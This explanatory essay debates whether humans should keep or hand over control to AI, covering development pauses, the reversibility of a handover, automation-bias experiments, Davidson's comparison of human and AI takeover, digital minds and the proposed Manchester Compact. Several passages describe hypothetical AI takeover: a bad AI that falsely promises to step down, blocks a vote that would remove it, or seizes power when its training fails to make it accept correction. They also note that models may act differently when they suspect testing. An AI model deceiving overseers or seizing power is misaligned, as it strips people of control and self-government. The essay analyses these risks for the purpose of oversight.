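A delay that barely postpones dangerous AI also barely postpones cures. By a simple calculation, postponing cures by two or three days would mean 330,000 to 490,000 more deaths, and the delay would make up for those deaths if it cut the chance of everyone dying by about one in 20,000. Six weeks of better security and alignment work could plausibly do that if the next model posed a serious danger. People won't learn in a few days whether AI would be a good successor, but making one model safer may be enough to justify the delay.

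Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because the only evidence of the original and new dates comes from Anthropic's documents. Anthropic had also told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. These facts make it hard for rivals to trust one another's pauses, though they don't mean the delay was fake.

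Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran these waiting periods through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

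The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After the 14-day announcement, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85 km/h. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had already responded to this sort of criticism by calling a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

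People who don't want to slow AI development now may still want the ability to do so later. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warning that society "may need the option to buy time" and lacked the tools to do so. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, supported this preparation but warned that slowing AI could also mean giving up new cures and cheap robotic labour.

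Option value also applies to waiting itself. Suppose building the means of slowing down takes 1 unit of resources, there is a 10 per cent chance of needing them, and they would then save 20 units. Building them is worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 unit on average. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous could still agree that this is worthwhile. But the means have to be built before they are needed, when it is easiest to put off building them.

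### Could people take control back?

There would be much less reason to wait if people could undo a handover. In the example, suppose that people who hand over to a bad AI have a chance q of noticing in time and returning to human rule worth 60. A handover today is then worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × q × 60 = 50 + 30q

A trial handover is better than keeping control for good if q is above one third, and better than waiting for the 80 per cent test if q is above two thirds. It would also give people evidence they could not get in a laboratory, because they would see what the AI did with real power.

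q is the chance of getting control back from a bad AI. A good AI would probably step down if people asked, but its promise to do so doesn't raise q, because a bad AI would make the same promise. People would need a way to take back control without the AI's consent.

In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with sweeping powers for up to six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave up the office. Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC with no time limit. He eventually resigned, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. By then, armies were often more loyal to their generals than to the Republic. A time limit on an AI government would likewise do little if the AI controlled everyone who could enforce it.

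People could improve their chances by choosing carefully which powers to hand over first. They might let AI set bus timetables and hospital budgets long before letting it command soldiers or rewrite its own code, and they might never allow those last two. They could also make each grant of power expire unless voters renewed it, so that control would return to people if voters did nothing.

To have a real choice about taking back control, people would have to remain able to use it. Voters will not switch off a system they depend on for food. Society would need human crews who could run the power grid and human judges who still decided cases, even though machines did both better. Suppose that without such practice the chance of recovery began at 100 per cent and each year lost a tenth of what remained. It would drop below two thirds in the fourth year and below one third in the eleventh. After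 20 years it would be about 12 per cent, so a review then would come far too late.

If people could take back control too easily, the arrangement would have the drawback Adelstein sees in an elected AI president, which is that voters could dismiss it for an unpopular moral decision. A cooling-off period might help, such as requiring two votes held five years apart. This would give the AI time to show that an unpopular decision was right, but it would also give a bad AI time to prevent the second vote.

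In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz wrote that the proposed alternatives to letting AI take charge either involve something worse or are too unstable to last. The only plan he considers no worse than a handover is not to build superintelligence. He offers this as a judgement rather than a proof, but nobody has yet shown in detail how people could take control back from a superintelligence that resisted.

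A handover might also become permanent because people concluded that reversing it would be wrong. An AI government could create billions of digital minds within a few years, and if they were conscious, they would have interests in how society was run. Returning to human rule would then mean taking power away from a population much larger than the human one. People might decide against it even if they had the legal right and the means. Anyone who wanted a trial handover to remain reversible would therefore have to limit the creation of such minds until the trial was over.

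## Can people keep control, and would they use it well?

Waiting before handing control to AI makes sense only if people are really in charge while they wait and would use their power no worse than AI would. Both premises are open to doubt.

### When the final say is only a signature

Suppose a benefits office requires an official to approve every decision that its AI system recommends. If ten officials split 10,000 recommendations over an eight-hour day, each has about 29 seconds per case. They have the legal power to reject a recommendation, but no time to judge whether they should. An office that hired enough staff to read every file would cost more to run than other offices and would come under pressure to stop. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes a similar problem in war, where AI can shorten the time between finding a target and attacking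 it from hours to minutes or seconds.

People also tend to trust machines even when they have time to check. The same article mentions drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers, and an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A company may therefore want to keep a human reviewer even if the reviewer never changes anything.

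### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted it about 80 per cent of the time. They were also more confident than the people who worked alone (77 per cent on average, against 65), although about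 half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people stop reasoning and adopt the AI's answer as their own. Someone who uses a calculator, by contrast, still decides what to calculate and whether the result makes sense.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, about as long as the benefits officials have. When these people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6 per cent of the time. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right.

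| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback made people twice as likely to reject a wrong answer, but people still did much worse with a faulty chatbot than without one. Officials rarely get such quick feedback, because it can take years to find out whether a budget or a law has worked, and people may never agree. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when they have an incentive to be accurate.

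The results also suggest why an organisation might get rid of its reviewers. Suppose an AI system is right 99 per cent of the time, and its reviewers behave like the people in the first experiment, who rejected 20 per cent of the wrong answers but also 7 per cent of the right ones. In 10,000 decisions, they would catch about 20 of the 100 mistakes and overturn about 700 correct decisions. Real reviewers would probably overrule the system less often if they knew it was this reliable, but then they would also catch fewer mistakes.

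These experiments can't show how often people surrender their judgement in ordinary life, because the puzzles were designed to mislead and participants had no reason to expect sabotage. Wharton's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) grants that deferring to AI can be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's rare mistakes, and people who are used to the AI being right are likely to miss them.

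Some professions have found ways to stay alert. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, and airport scanners insert fake images of weapons to test the people watching the screen. A tax office could likewise plant errors in its AI's recommendations and reward officials who caught them. This would work less well for a decision such as whether to go to war, because nobody could establish the right answer to test officials against.

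### Passing on a moral decision

Most Americans tell pollsters that humans should make all major decisions, but people may feel differently when a decision is theirs. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, to choose whether a donation would buy a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven children. The researchers made one in ten of these donations. Some participants could pass the choice to another participant, and 7 per cent of them did. Others could pass it to an AI, and 17 per cent did. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 18 and 28 per cent.

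In the larger samples, people delegated to the AI slightly more often when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (30 per cent against 26 per cent), but they delegated to another person less often. People who could use the AI also rated its moral ability a little higher when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech think people talked themselves into trusting the AI because they wanted to shed responsibility. That is plausible, but when the students explained why they had delegated to the AI, 44 per cent said it would decide better and only 19 per cent mentioned responsibility.

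In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman found a similar effect when people's own money was at stake. They gave people $10 to divide with somebody else. About 35 per cent chose to involve ChatGPT, although this took much longer, and they gave away significantly less than the rest. Because they chose to use it, they may also have differed in other ways. But selfishness is an unlikely explanation, because people with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve ChatGPT.

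Most people in both studies still made the decision without AI. In Hüholt and Szech's larger samples, though, 41 per cent of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17 per cent of those who found it very easy. This is awkward for anyone who, like Pope Leo, wants people to keep decisions about life, freedom and force, because those decisions are often very difficult.

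### What people let Claude decide

The largest study of deference in real use is *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They used AI models to rate the conversations and checked a sample of the ratings against human judgement.

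About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs, and the other two kinds of severe risk were rarer. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". About one conversation in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted against their values, but this is probably an undercount because people seldom return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

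In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Conversations at these risk levels also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell why.

The low rates are reassuring about individual users but are weak evidence about humanity's control of its future. The study defines disempowerment by what happens to people, not by what they remain able to do. In its example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without being disempowered. By the same reasoning, people in the comfortable town could forget how to govern and still count as empowered, as long as they understood their situation and the AI's decisions fitted their values. They would be helpless only if they wanted to change how the town was run.

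### Owners and voters

People can stay in charge without doing everything themselves. *Who's in Charge?* points out that deference is not in itself disempowerment, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors. Shareholders can own an airline without knowing how to fly, and voters can choose a finance minister without being able to write a budget. Both groups keep control by judging the results and replacing people who do the job badly.

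This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that automation alone ends human control. AI might even make control easier, because replacing one company's AI system with another's could be quicker than reforming a stubborn civil service. But voters and owners need reliable information about how things are going, an alternative to switch to, and courts and police that will enforce the change.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken voting and consumer choice themselves. One weak point is the information that voters and consumers rely on. Suppose ten journalists check a government's figures, and each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing an error. There is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will notice it if they work independently, but that chance may be close to 20 per cent if all ten rely on the same AI model.

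Shareholders also have less control than their legal rights suggest. Managers of a large company with many small shareholders can often do much as they like until a big investor intervenes, and even that investor depends on honest auditors and courts. In the redundancy scenario, AI systems might be the managers, auditors and judges. People could still rule through them, but only if some systems had good reason to expose the others' failures.

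### A takeover by a few people

Even if humanity could keep control, a few people might use AI to take it from everyone else. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leaned towards thinking this would be worse than a takeover by AI.

Like Adelstein, Davidson thought developers can train AI to be decent, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. Developers can also monitor a model much more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Davidson therefore expected the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person.

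Even if AIs had better values than people on average, an AI that seized power could be worse than a person who did, because the average member of either group might never seize power. Suppose the values of ten people score between 40 and 60, with an average of 50, while those of ten AIs score between 10 and 90, with an average of 60. If only the worst member of each group would seize power, the human ruler would score 40 and the AI ruler would score 10.

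Davidson accepted that this selection effect counts against AI, but thought it was fairly weak. An AI might seize power because its training failed to make it cooperative and willing to accept correction, even if that training gave it mostly good aims. If an AI's willingness to seize power was unrelated to how good its aims were, the AI ruler in the example would have an expected score of 60. He thought people who would seize the world were more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and might want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI with strange goals would have no such motive. He also expected an AI ruler to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler could avoid them by taking an AI's advice.

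He had doubts about his own argument. Future models may learn mostly from tasks that a computer scores, which would reward speed and efficient use of resources rather than kindness. An AI with those drives might waste much of the future. A dictator who had nothing left to fear might also become less cruel.

In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant objected that training often produces goals nobody intended. For example, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers in the pictures instead. The participant also thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to kill everyone, since hardly any competent person wants human extinction. They added that even a terrible regime might fall as long as people survive.

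Another participant replied that every conqueror so far has needed other people. Hitler needed supporters, but a dictator with AI soldiers and AI companions might not. The first participant expected even a tyrant to want love, admiration or fear from real people. That may be true of most tyrants, but people kept alive to fear one would still suffer.

Davidson's case also rests partly on how kindly today's models behave, but another participant noted that models in simulated bargaining games have no money to win or lose.

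Davidson compared two ways of seizing power, and the redundancy scenario may involve neither. If people gradually gave AI systems more responsibility, the process would not have selected for the AIs most willing to break rules. On his premises, such AIs would probably rule better than one that took over by force. But a democratic government would also be better than a dictator, since voters have some chance to reject narcissists. His argument is therefore strongest against letting a small group control the most capable AI, and much weaker against control by people in general.

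### How people might treat digital minds

Decent people can also take part in cruelty without intending it, as they do in factory farming. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. Most are chickens, and a large share spend their short lives in crowded sheds. Many people who would never hurt a hen buy the cheapest eggs, because they don't see the sheds and the hens can't vote or complain. Companies could likewise own digital minds, and customers would benefit from the minds' work without seeing the conditions they work in.

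The comparison with hens may be too pessimistic. Crowding hens saves money because space is expensive, but a happy digital mind might cost no more to run than a miserable one. Unlike a hen, a digital mind could also describe its experience, although this would be weak evidence because its owner could train it to say that it was content or felt nothing.

People's beliefs about AI minds may also depend on what is convenient. In Hüholt and Szech's experiment, people who could pass a real decision to an AI rated its capacity for feelings such as compassion slightly higher than people for whom the decision was hypothetical. Believing the AI had feelings was convenient in that case, but someone who profits from an AI's work would find it more convenient to believe it had none.

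Human societies can reform, though. In 1999 the European Union agreed to ban the barest hen cages from 2012, and in 2018 Californians voted by a large majority to require cage-free eggs. Many people evidently vote for better treatment than they pay for in shops. But the EU ban took 13 years to come into force, and a company could create a billion digital minds in far less time.

Whether digital minds suffer could be the most important fact about a human-run future, because there could be so many of them. If there were 1,000 for each person, and each mattered a hundredth as much, their combined interests would count ten times as much as humanity's. The same world could be excellent if the machines felt nothing.

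Even if people might mistreat digital minds, it doesn't follow that AI should govern. People have enslaved other people, so an AI government might also exploit digital minds, including copies of itself. The more direct conclusion is that people should not create digital minds in huge numbers before they know what those minds feel. People could also give them legal protection before giving them votes, for example by appointing guardians who could sue on their behalf. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument against living under a kind master also has reason to object to being a kind master of digital minds.

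### Which humans would be in control?

"Human control" could mean that everyone has a real say, that one government decides, or that one company's managers decide. The arguments for keeping people in charge support some of these arrangements much more strongly than others.

| Reason for human control | Everyone has a real say | One elected government decides | One company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
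| Freedom from a master | Strong support | Strong for its voters, weak for foreigners | Almost none |
| A people's right to govern itself | Strong support | Strong for its voters, weak for foreigners | Almost none |
| Someone must answer for decisions | Some, since responsibility is spread thinly | Strong while courts and voters can act | Some, while a state can enforce the law |
| Attachment to humanity | Strong support | Some, since most of humanity has no say | Weak, since only a few people have a say |
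| Keeping choices open | Strong, if people can agree on changes | Strong while elections are free | Weak, since owners may fix what suits them |

If the US government alone controlled the most powerful AI, Kenyans would live under a power they could not vote out, and might reasonably ask how much better this was than rule by the AI. In the online discussion of Davidson's essay, one participant was not confident that even control by the US government would be good. The executives who argued in November 2026 for keeping humans in charge run companies that would gain great power if the humans in charge turned out to be the owners of AI.

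### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
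- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to it at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

An agreement like this could help prevent a sudden loss of control, because governments would learn of dangerous behaviour sooner and developers would find it harder to hide. It would do less to prevent a gradual loss. If officials slowly stopped overruling their AI systems, there would be no single incident to report. None of the four aims limits how much of an economy or an army can run without people, or how few people can own the systems that run it. A country could meet all four aims and its citizens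 could still lose their bargaining power to AI, even if that AI was perfectly obedient.

The first aim also doesn't specify whose wishes count. Burnham says elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future. This favours voters over companies, but not every G20 government faces free elections.

The most important countries may also not sign the agreement. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. More than 20 countries have backed a separate Finnish-led declaration for human control and compulsory testing before release. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* notes that the United States, China and Britain had not backed it. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security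 Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

The institute still has to publish detailed standards for the G20 to discuss. The standards could address gradual loss of control by requiring governments to report how often officials overrule AI advice and to keep enough trained people to run essential services without AI.

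### What companies tell their models

AI companies also publish rules for their models. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight at the current stage of AI development. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse it, but it should not resist by lying, sabotaging work or evading monitoring. It should also refuse to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec states that humanity should control how AI is used, and tells models not to pursue aims of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources.

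If models followed these rules, both kinds of takeover that Davidson compared would be harder, because even an automated army might refuse to join a coup. But the company that writes the rules can also change them, and a government might demand a version without them. No one can be sure that a model will follow its rules outside tests either, since models being tested often suspect it.

Training can also fall short of what the rules require. *Who's in Charge?* examined the kind of scoring model that developers use to reward good answers in training. The researchers trained one to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and tested it on 360 invented conversations that tempted Claude to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how likely Claude was to do so.

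The rules would do even less about a gradual loss of influence. A model that obeyed all of them would still help a firm replace its staff or a minister draft a law, because each request is legitimate. Anthropic's constitution does include a rule against Claude encouraging dependence that users would not endorse on reflection. But users tend to approve of conversations in which they give up their own judgement, so a company that applied this rule strictly might lose customers to one that did not.
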